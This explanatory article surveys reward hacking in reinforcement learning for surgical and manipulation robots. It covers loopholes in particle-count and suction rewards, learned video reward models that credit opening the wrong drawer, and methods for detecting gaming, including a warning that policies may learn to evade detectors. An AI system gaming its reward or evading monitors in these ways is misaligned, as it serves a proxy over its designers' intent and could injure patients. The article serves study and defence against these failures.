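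The particle counts could change for reasons other than good rinsing. Each particle has a number that records whether it came from the clot or the spray, and neighbouring particles average their numbers as they mix. A clot particle counts as diluted once its number passes a threshold. The count excludes particles that spill out of the container, and the task ends when "enough" of the clot is diluted. If "enough" means a share of the remaining particles, splashing undiluted blood over the edge would help finish the task.

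Spilling could also be rewarded in the suction task. The text describes a reward for particles removed from the container, while the table refers to particles suctioned. Under the text's wording, flinging liquid out of the container might earn as much reward as suctioning it. These loopholes are theoretical, and the researchers report no policy that used them.

The paper reports that, without two reward terms for switching the spray on and off at the right time, the policy easily learned to leave it on. Constant spraying probably dilutes the clot, so the policy may have completed the task as the reward defined it, but surgeons wouldn't want liquid sprayed everywhere. The paper gives no figures for this behaviour.

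As a side effect, the repair rewards a robot for staying far from the clot with the spray off. The robot receives 0.02 at each decision, or up to 4 per episode if the simulator adds the term once per decision. That is nearly as much as the bonus for finishing, although a policy that dilutes many particles gets far more.

The researchers also decided against training a single policy to do both jobs because they expected that a reward for removing all the blood would teach it to use suction alone. Rinsing makes clots less sticky and helps keep them from clogging the instrument, but a count of removed particles doesn't include that benefit.

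For the real robot, they weighed what was left in the container, a measure that had no part in the reward. They started each irrigation trial with about 5.5 grams of watered-down ketchup. After the policy had rinsed it and a person had sucked up the liquid, an average of 2.1 grams remained, compared with 1.9 grams when a person did both. This is fairly good evidence that the irrigation policy had learned to rinse and wasn't just exploiting the particle count, though it comes from only ten trials with the policy.

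### Grasps, cuts and suction as simulated events

A simulator often registers a grasp, a cut or a removal using a rule that is simpler than the physical event, and a policy needs to satisfy only that rule.

In simulated suction, for example, a cone-shaped force field pulls nearby particles towards the tool, and each particle that comes close enough disappears and earns a reward of 0.03. Touching the tissue for one step brings a penalty of the same size, so the reward encourages a policy to hover above the liquid. Hovering would achieve little in an operation, because a real suction tool has to touch the liquid.

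The real suction trials don't show the tool hovering. On average, 2.6 of about 22 grams remained in one set of trials, and 2.2 of about 31 grams in another. The failures the researchers describe are missed pools and excessive force, and they stopped nine trials because the tool pressed too hard.

Simulators often use a similar shortcut for grasping. Scheikl and colleagues describe an earlier surgical simulator, dVRL, that represents a grasp by attaching one object to another, without modelling collision and friction. In the kidney task, fat similarly sticks to a nearby gripper.

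If a simulator registers a grasp based on distance alone, a gripper could arrive sideways with its jaws shut and still be credited with one. The simulated fat would follow the gripper and the reward would rise, so nothing in the reward would train the policy to place the jaws around the tissue. On a patient, the gripper would come away empty. This example is hypothetical, and there may be no published case of a policy learning this behavior.

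The kidney study offers some evidence that its policies did not rely heavily on grasps that work only in the simulator, since they exposed about as much of the synthetic tumour on the real arm as they had in simulation. But the task used small movements of a gripper that was already near the fat, so a policy with more freedom to turn and approach might find worse shortcuts.

A stricter rule would require the jaws to close with tissue between them, touch it on both sides, and keep hold of it during a short pull. LapGym can reward the number of contacts between the gripper and the gallbladder, but the default weight for this reward is zero.

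In one LapGym task, a hook has to free a flap of tissue from a board by cutting the connective tissue underneath, without damaging the flap. The policy receives a reward of 0.5 for cutting connective tissue and a penalty of 0.1 for cutting the flap, so it would still gain 0.4 if it cut both in the same step.

The task ends successfully when the flap is completely detached, whether or not it is intact. Policies trained on images succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts, but this figure doesn't measure how often they damaged the flap. The reward for LapGym's rope-cutting task is stricter. It adds 5 for cutting the right rope, subtracts 5 for cutting a wrong one, and subtracts another 20 if the robot cuts so many wrong ropes that it can no longer finish.

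### Can a robot shorten its path by vibrating?

Shahid and colleagues' review gives "minimising path length by tool vibration" as an example of reward hacking. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because vibration lengthens the path. A tool that moves 30 mm in a straight line has a path length of 30 mm. If it also shakes 1 mm out and back 100 times, the path grows to 230 mm. A policy could minimise path length without doing the task by keeping the tool still.

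A measurement fault could hide the extra distance. If a program recorded the tool's position ten times a second and the tool shook at exactly that rate, the program would record it at the same point in its swing every time, and the measured path length would be zero. But keeping the tool still would give the same measured length, so the policy would gain nothing by shaking it.

Shahid and colleagues cite two references for the claim but describe no robot, task or measured path. Their summary of individual studies doesn't include an example of vibration either. In a later table, they list vibration again as a way to "accumulate reward" in cauterising tissue and in long tasks, and estimate that it reduces success by about 55 percentage points.

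That estimate is hard to use. The review labels it as derived from simulation but doesn't show the calculation. It also rates the failure as medium to high, although any reduction above 40 points is critical on its own scale. The claim about path length is best treated as unverified.

Vibrating does make sense as a way to collect a reward for progress or contact repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell report a story from David Andre and Astro Teller, who trained a football-playing robot and rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The anecdote is secondhand, but the mechanism is clear, since each new touch earned reward and breaking contact wasn't penalized. The review's example may be a garbled version of a case like this.

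### Rewards written by language models

Choosing these terms and weights is slow, and some researchers have handed the work to language models. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot task and a description of the goal. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions. The researchers' system trained a policy on each one and used a separate success measure, written by people, to pick the best. GPT-4 then received statistics from the training run and wrote an improved batch.

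The generated rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. However, this comparison used the same success measure that was used to select the generated rewards. If a policy could satisfy that measure without doing the task, the search would tend to favour rewards that produced this behaviour.

Suppose the success measure for tissue retraction checks only whether the gripper has reached the lifting point. A generated reward that trains the robot to make quick, badly placed grasps could then score higher than one that trains it to expose the tumour. Trying more candidate rewards would make this more likely, since the search would have more chances to find one that scores well on the faulty measure.

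Shahid and colleagues describe a blood-suction system in which a language model chooses where to suction first and a policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the tool. A poor choice by the language model could send the tool to the wrong pool of blood, but it wouldn't change how the reward scores the tool's movements.

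## Learned models that score a robot from video

A reward written by a language model is still a formula, so a real robot needs either extra sensors to compute it or a person to watch and score every attempt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a severe limit on reinforcement learning outside the simulator, because human scoring is labour-intensive and hand-written formulas are brittle.

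A learned visual reward model replaces the formula with a neural network. The network receives images of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score. One network can score many tasks, and it needs only a camera, which would suit keyhole surgery. But its score is still a proxy reward, and a designer can't search billions of network weights for loopholes as they could a formula with five terms.

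### How RoboReward and Robometer produce a score

Both models build on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which is a network already trained on large collections of images and text.

RoboReward takes a video of a whole attempt and returns an integer score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no visible progress towards the goal, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the final scene meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after experiments in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while a learned yes-or-no score worked significantly worse.

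A reward model needs examples of failure, but most public robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by cutting some videos short, so that the robot stops partway through the task, and by keeping others whole but changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or as a complete failure at cleaning the pot. Other AI models wrote and checked these labels. With the addition of real attempts that people had scored, the training set contained 45,072 examples.

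Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a model trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each video frame, it estimates the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better.

In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5 whatever the robot is doing. Failed attempts have no such natural label, so Liang and colleagues used them in comparisons, in which a success should rank above a failure at the same task. They also played parts of successful videos backwards, giving them falling progress labels, and paired videos with instructions from other tasks, giving those a progress label of 0.

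In scenes new to the model, training on progress labels alone produced final scores that averaged only 0.08 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. Adding comparisons to the training widened the gap to 0.24, and adding the failed recordings as well widened it to 0.32.

Neither training method ensures that the network learns which of two similar objects an instruction means. Lee and colleagues' prompt for writing new instructions allows a different object at a score of 1 but forbids switching to another instance, such as from "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door", at scores of 3 and 4. Robometer's mismatched instructions come from anywhere in its data, so most probably describe a different scene or action. A network could reject nearly all of these without distinguishing one drawer from the drawer above it.

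### Evidence that learned scores improve robots

Both groups used their models to train real robot arms that already had a weak policy. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Tested by | Before training | Trained on RoboReward | Trained on other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | Lee and colleagues | 5% | 50% | 75% (a person's marks), 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
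| Open a drawer | Lee and colleagues | 10% | 80% | 90% (a person's marks), 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
| A one-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 55% | 85% (Robometer) |
| A two-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 70% (Robometer) |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robots. With only 20 trials, the smaller differences could be chance, but the rises from 1 success to 10 and from 4 to 17 probably are not. Learned rewards can teach a robot something useful, though a person's marks worked better in both comparisons.

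Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's weaker results partly to its often giving the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They report that with Robometer, the policy learned to avoid moving the wrong object. They give no count of these mistakes, so this part of the evidence is anecdotal.

Lee and colleagues also propose choosing a reward model by its accuracy on stored videos, without training a robot on it. On three simulated tasks, models whose scores were closer to the true ones produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. From this they conclude that accuracy on stored videos is an effective guide to how well training will go. Later experiments with a drawer and some cubes showed that this measure can miss some problems.

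### Opening the wrong drawer

In the preprint *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on both reward models. Without using either model's score, they then checked the robot's behavior for wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object.

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm falls short of this but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm beyond its starting point. In the stacking task, the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and the wrong object is a decoy cube that is either blue or nearly the same red. The labels come from privileged state (joint positions and contacts), which the reward models never receive.

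The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a short sequence of movements. After it had learned from demonstrations, Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames. Other runs used RoboReward or true task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

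Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
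| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 points under true completion is within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in every row, so the learned rewards caused the extra wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues extended the comparison to eight runs each with Robometer and with true completion, and the gap was still 8.3 points.

The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related experiment, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures met this test for success, compared with only 73 per cent of real successes.

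The figures for wrong-object failures also exclude attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Across all attempts, the share in which the upper drawer opened by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with true completion.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials. This rose to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with true completion. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer runs did worse than all three completion runs.

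The upper drawer started partly open, which may have made the mistake unusually easy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned rewards can teach this behaviour, but it does not show how often they do.

Whether the trained policy was better than the original depends on how harmful its mistakes are. In 100 attempts, it opened the right drawer about 10 more times than the original did, and the wrong one about 11 more times. Training helped if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than doing nothing, but it brought no net benefit if a mistake does as much harm as a success does good. The same result could therefore be reward hacking or an improvement under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy. In surgery, cutting the wrong structure is usually far worse than cutting nothing.

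### Why accuracy and success rates gave no warning

Designers commonly trust a reward model if it scores successes higher than failures and the robot succeeds more often as training proceeds. Robometer passed both tests on the drawer task.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups, here successes and failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

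On the original policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539. The overall figure hides this weakness because it is a weighted average:

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong-object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so λ was 0.17. The robot made little progress in most of the other 352, and Robometer separated those 352 from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The weighted average is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or about 0.85. If Robometer had ranked successes and wrong-object failures at random, the average would have fallen only to about 0.84.

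Luo and colleagues also rescored stored videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer gave a higher average score to attempts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75) than to attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

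This weakness could be dangerous in an operation. Suppose the instruction is to clip the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the robot clips the nearby common bile duct instead. The video would show an instrument neatly closing a clip on a duct. A model that judges the action well but doesn't connect the name to the right structure could give the video a nearly perfect score despite the serious injury.

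### Which outcomes training makes more common

The success rate gave no warning because success and wrong-object failures rose together. A short calculation explains why. Suppose training maximises the average reward but charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(τ) is the probability that the original policy produces attempt τ, and π(τ) is the probability under the new policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

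At the best π, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't raise the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be equal for every attempt:

r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β = constant

Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by the exponential of its reward. When β is large, so that the policy moves only slightly, the share of attempts with outcome c becomes approximately

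p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (average reward of c − average reward of all attempts) / β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if success scores higher.

In a constructed example, 20 per cent of attempts succeed and score 0.65, 15 per cent involve the wrong object and score 0.60, and 65 per cent fail in other ways and score 0.15. The overall average is about 0.32, so both successes and wrong-object failures are well above it. The exact formula gives these shares:

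| Strength of training | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Weak (β = 0.5) | 34.8% | 23.6% | 41.6% |
| Stronger (β = 0.1) | 67.7% | 30.8% | 1.5% |
| Very strong (β = 0.02) | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

Training first replaces ordinary failures with both of the higher-scoring outcomes. The small difference between 0.65 and 0.60 begins to matter only when ordinary failures have almost gone. If the wrong-object failures scored 0.70 instead, weak training would still raise success, to 33.1 per cent, but very strong training would reduce it to 9.9 per cent.

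The drawer scores were close to those in the table: 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Luo and colleagues also saw wrong-object failures become the most common outcome in a restricted version of the experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sets of starting noise. They did two runs with a training method called GRPO. In the first, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the second, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64, while successes fell from 10 to 4.

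PPO doesn't follow this formula exactly. Reweighting the original policy's drawer attempts predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, but in eight Robometer runs they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. The results differ partly because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting only changes how often the old behaviour occurs.

### Predicting the effect before training

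Because the rule uses only the original policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on the stacking task. The original policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so whenever it favoured one position more, it took the cube in the other position less often. A wrong-object stack therefore replaced a correct stack, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

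Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks when that position held a nearly red decoy, but not when it held the target. They also trained one group of policies on a mixture of red and blue decoys. They again predicted no increase for this group, because Robometer scored the blue decoy low enough to outweigh the higher score for the second position.

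| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first case, training on true success eliminated the wrong-object stacks. In the other two, Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 per cent, which fits Liang and colleagues' report that it can train a robot to leave the wrong object alone.

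The jump to 69 per cent is striking, but half of the original policy's 48 training demonstrations stacked the decoy, so it already had as much practice at the wrong task as at the right one. A policy trained only on correct demonstrations would stack the wrong object less often, so the reward would have fewer of these mistakes to reinforce.

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a designer can run before training:

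- Run the original policy once, for a few hundred attempts.
- Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
- Score the attempts with the reward model.
- Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they could replace.

Where there is no simulator state, a person can label the videos. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It was correct in all nine sets of experiments, and in seven of them the prediction came before the training. But the nine sets share two tasks and three starting policies, so they are far from independent.

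A designer also has to understand something about the policy to choose the right comparison. With the target in the second position, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. A designer who compared those two averages, as in the drawer task, would have rejected a reward that worked. The check also covers only the failures that someone has thought to label.

### Putting the other objects back

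The wrong-object failures scored well because the video showed a drawer opening or a cube landing on the block. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence by re-rendering the eight frames after each attempt. For each frame, they restored the simulator to that moment and moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, leaving the robot and the named objects where they were. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

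If the robot opened the upper drawer, the redrawn video shows the arm moving in front of a drawer that hasn't changed. On the original policy's attempts, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had been so harmful, the re-rendered reward eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the ordinary Robometer policies, and success rates were similar.

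Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule cancelled the reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer slightly, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts to recognise success, and this was another repair that worked. They tested it from a different starting policy, which already had some training on learned rewards. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit in that experiment.

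Re-rendering needs no labels for individual attempts, but it needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that stores every object's position, so it can't directly score a robot that trains in the real world. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training the policy in simulation and then moving it to the arm.

Soft tissue would be a harder case than drawers and cubes, which are rigid and separate, because pulling on fat also moves the kidney beneath it. If the simulator put the kidney back but left the fat where it was, the two might overlap or separate, and the reward model would have to score a physically impossible image.

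The reset could also hide injuries. In a hypothetical example, a gripper lifts the fat as instructed but drags a loop of bowel out of place. The bowel isn't named in the instruction, so the simulator puts it back before drawing the frames, and the robot loses no reward. A surgical version would need to separately measure harm to everything not named in the instruction.

### Scoring generated video

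Some groups now apply reinforcement learning to world models, which are networks that generate video of how a scene might change. Here the policy is the video generator, and its actions are steps in producing a picture. A faulty reward can teach the generator to make misleading videos without any robot moving.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained generators of robot videos on two general-purpose video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They describe four kinds of reward hacking:

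- Occlusion: blur, shadow or an object in front hides a physical error. Their example scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.
- Little motion: the robot stays almost still, which leaves less to go wrong. The example scored 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction.
- A simpler background: the generator leaves out detail that it might draw badly. The example scored 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality.
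- Impossible physics: the video resembles the requested task but breaks physical laws. The example scored 3 out of 5 for physics.

An object that hides an error is like the flap of fat that covers a tumour, but these examples are weaker evidence of gaming than the drawer experiments. Two of the four scores are near the middle of their scale, and the video with impossible physics scored only 1 out of 5 for matching the instruction. Li and colleagues also report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. The scorers gave credit to bad videos, but these examples don't show that training made such videos more common.

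Their replacement is a vision-language model that works through a fixed procedure. It first describes what happens in 32 frames without receiving the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It separately lists what the instruction requires. It then compares the two, looks again at doubtful frames, and uses a program that tracks points from frame to frame. Fixed rules turn its judgements of the task (T), the physics (P) and the picture quality (V) into a reward:

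R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

Under this formula alone, a sharp, physically plausible video of a robot failing its task would still earn 0.30, because T is 0 while P and V are 1. Li and colleagues therefore added a rule that sets the reward to zero if the task has clearly failed or something essential is hidden from view. On 60 test videos that deserved no reward, the full procedure gave a positive score to 48 without this rule and to none with it. With a different vision-language model, the rule reduced the number from 51 to 3.

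VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave positive scores to all 60, although that comparison disadvantages scorers that seldom return exactly zero. An automatic system labeled the test videos, and Li and colleagues had used the same videos while developing their procedure, so the procedure could be less accurate on new videos.

Generators trained with the new reward and a new way of varying their videos gained 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100 on questions about whether the videos showed the right content. Li and colleagues did not test whether a robot that uses these generators performs its tasks better.

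## How designers detect a policy that games its reward

A designer can look for gaming before training, by examining the reward formula, and then during and after training, by examining the policy. The early checks take the least effort, but the later ones can catch failures that the designer did not anticipate.

### Scoring deliberate failures before training

Designers can test a reward before training by scoring scripted policies, which are short programs that make a simulated robot follow a fixed behavior. The designer writes several that are meant to fail the task: one does nothing, one hovers over the tissue, one covers the target, and one parks the gripper in front of the lens. The designer then calculates the return for each script and for a competent demonstration, using the discount factor and time limit planned for training. If any failing script earns a higher return than the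 demonstration, the reward needs changing.

The pixel-based removal reward from the tumour example gives higher scores for covering the tumour or blocking the lens than for a good removal, so the test reveals the loophole before any training.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine of the reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of surgical rewards.

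A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the success rate p at which attempting the task earns as much, on average, as doing nothing:

p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(accident) = G(nothing)

In an invented surgical example, success earns 1, tearing the tissue loses 0.5 and doing nothing earns 0. Operating and doing nothing have the same expected return if one in three attempts succeeds, so the reward favours operating even if the robot tears tissue in almost two of every three attempts. None of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested this way required safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, though one of the nine was for a racing game.

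A designer can also test a whole ranking at once. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose that a person rank several runs from best to worst, and that the designer compare this ranking with the order of their returns. If there are no ties, the agreement between the two is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

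Suppose a surgeon ranks removing 90 per cent of the tumour first, removing half second, doing nothing third and covering the tumour last. The pixel reward ranks covering it first and keeps the other three in the surgeon's order. The two rankings agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so the score is 0. If nobody had thought to include the covered tumour, the score would have been a perfect 1.

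Muslimani and colleagues tried the method in a small study, with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and a simple test problem. The practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at choosing a reward that produced a good policy when they saw the score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the method to people who are adjusting a reward's weights by hand.

These tests work only if someone thinks of the right failure and scripts it well. A script that leaves 60 of the 400 tumour pixels uncovered scores 0.85, so the reward passes the test, even though a trained policy could learn to cover the remaining 60.

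Scripted tests can also miss a learning trap, in which early attempts at a task score lower than avoiding it. The reward for the robot hand that did not press a block would have passed, because pressing gently earned more than hovering. Adding a script that attempts the task clumsily would help, since a trap is likely if hovering scores higher than that attempt.

For a learned reward model, the designer can use the original policy's own attempts in place of scripts, as Luo and colleagues did.

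### Plotting reward against the outcome

During training, the designer can regularly run the current policy from a fixed set of starting positions and record the average reward and the average of an outcome that the reward doesn't use, such as the volume of tumour removed. If the reward keeps rising while the outcome stalls or gets worse, the policy may be gaming its reward.

Designers can compare the reward with the actual outcome, which a simulator can measure from privileged state that the policy does not observe. The comparison cannot reveal gaming if the outcome and the reward come from the same reading. For example, a plot of a pixel-based reward against the number of visible tumour pixels would show perfect agreement even while the policy learned to cover the tumour.

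Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made this comparison in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards, with three kinds of fault that also occur in surgical rewards:

- Wrong weights: the proxy measures the right things but undervalues one of them, as a surgical reward might if its penalty for touching tissue is tiny.
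- Wrong measure: the proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea, as the kidney reward uses the gripper's position in place of tumour exposure.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area, as when a force penalty for a wire in an artery uses only the force at its tip.

Pan and colleagues then made the policies more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward.

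In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars, including those joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, and the proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous motorway cars moving fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

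In four of the five cases, the policy abruptly switched strategy past a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In separate experiments, longer training, finer control and more accurate observations also tended to reduce the true reward. A surgical team should therefore repeat its checks after enlarging the network, training for longer or letting the gripper move in smaller steps.

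A positive correlation between reward and outcome does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards usually remained positively correlated across a policy's runs, even when the policy was hacking its reward.

One of the five cases is debatable. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which many patients would consider a good result.

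### When the outcome curve misleads

Sometimes reward and success rise together while a harmful failure also becomes more common, as wrong-object failures did in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments. In one set of five training runs, they compared attempts from the same starting situations before and after training. Of the attempts that had originally failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Both changes had appeared by the first checkpoint, so designers need to plot each kind of failure separately rather than wait for the reward and success curves to separate.

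*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes several other misleading measurements from training a simulated humanoid robot. At one stage the reward had no term for the waist, and the robot walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. It fell in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for a corrected version. It also earned more reward, although the two versions had different reward terms. A plot of reward against falls would have made the twisted robot look better.

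Averages can hide large errors. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees, but the program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement, so it recorded only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. A surgical robot that tugs with 15 newtons (N) for 5 steps of a 500-step episode adds only 0.15 N to its average force, so the designer should plot the peak force as well.

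Random exploration can make a policy appear to succeed. During training, Bora's robot seemed to raise its foot to 61 to 69 per cent of the target height. When Bora turned exploration off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all, because random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe. Bora recommends testing without exploration and counting the foot's height only while the foot carries less than 1 N. A retraction test could similarly count the tumour as exposed only while the gripper is holding the fat.

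The timing of a test can also distort its results. When Bora pushed all the simulated robots at the same point in their stride, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50 per cent. Pushing them at random moments fixed the problem, whereas testing more robots would only have made the wrong figures more precise. If a simulated patient breathes, tests should likewise start the robot at different points in the breath.

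Bora is the paper's only author, and these measurements come from one continuous line of training in simulation. They show that such faults occur, but not how common they are.

### Automatic detectors

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy without access to the true reward. The program compares the policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. At intervals during a run, it measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to each possible action. A larger difference makes the new policy more suspect.

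The detectors measured the difference between the probabilities using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities are identical. Each detector then used either the mean or the range of the differences over a run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Simulation and fault in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
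|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector did poorly in at least one case, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to trust. The samples were also tiny. The first row has only 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the AUROC by almost 0.05.

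In surgery, the trusted policy could be trained on surgeons' demonstrations. The detector would flag anything unusual, including a better technique, so a person would still have to judge the flagged behaviour. Pan and colleagues warn that if designers use a detector's output in training, the policy may learn to evade the detector.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested a set of detectors in 15 simulated environments, including four with walking or running machines. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes as gaming or normal. About 78 per cent of the episodes the detectors flagged were gaming, and the detectors found about 82 per cent of all gaming episodes.

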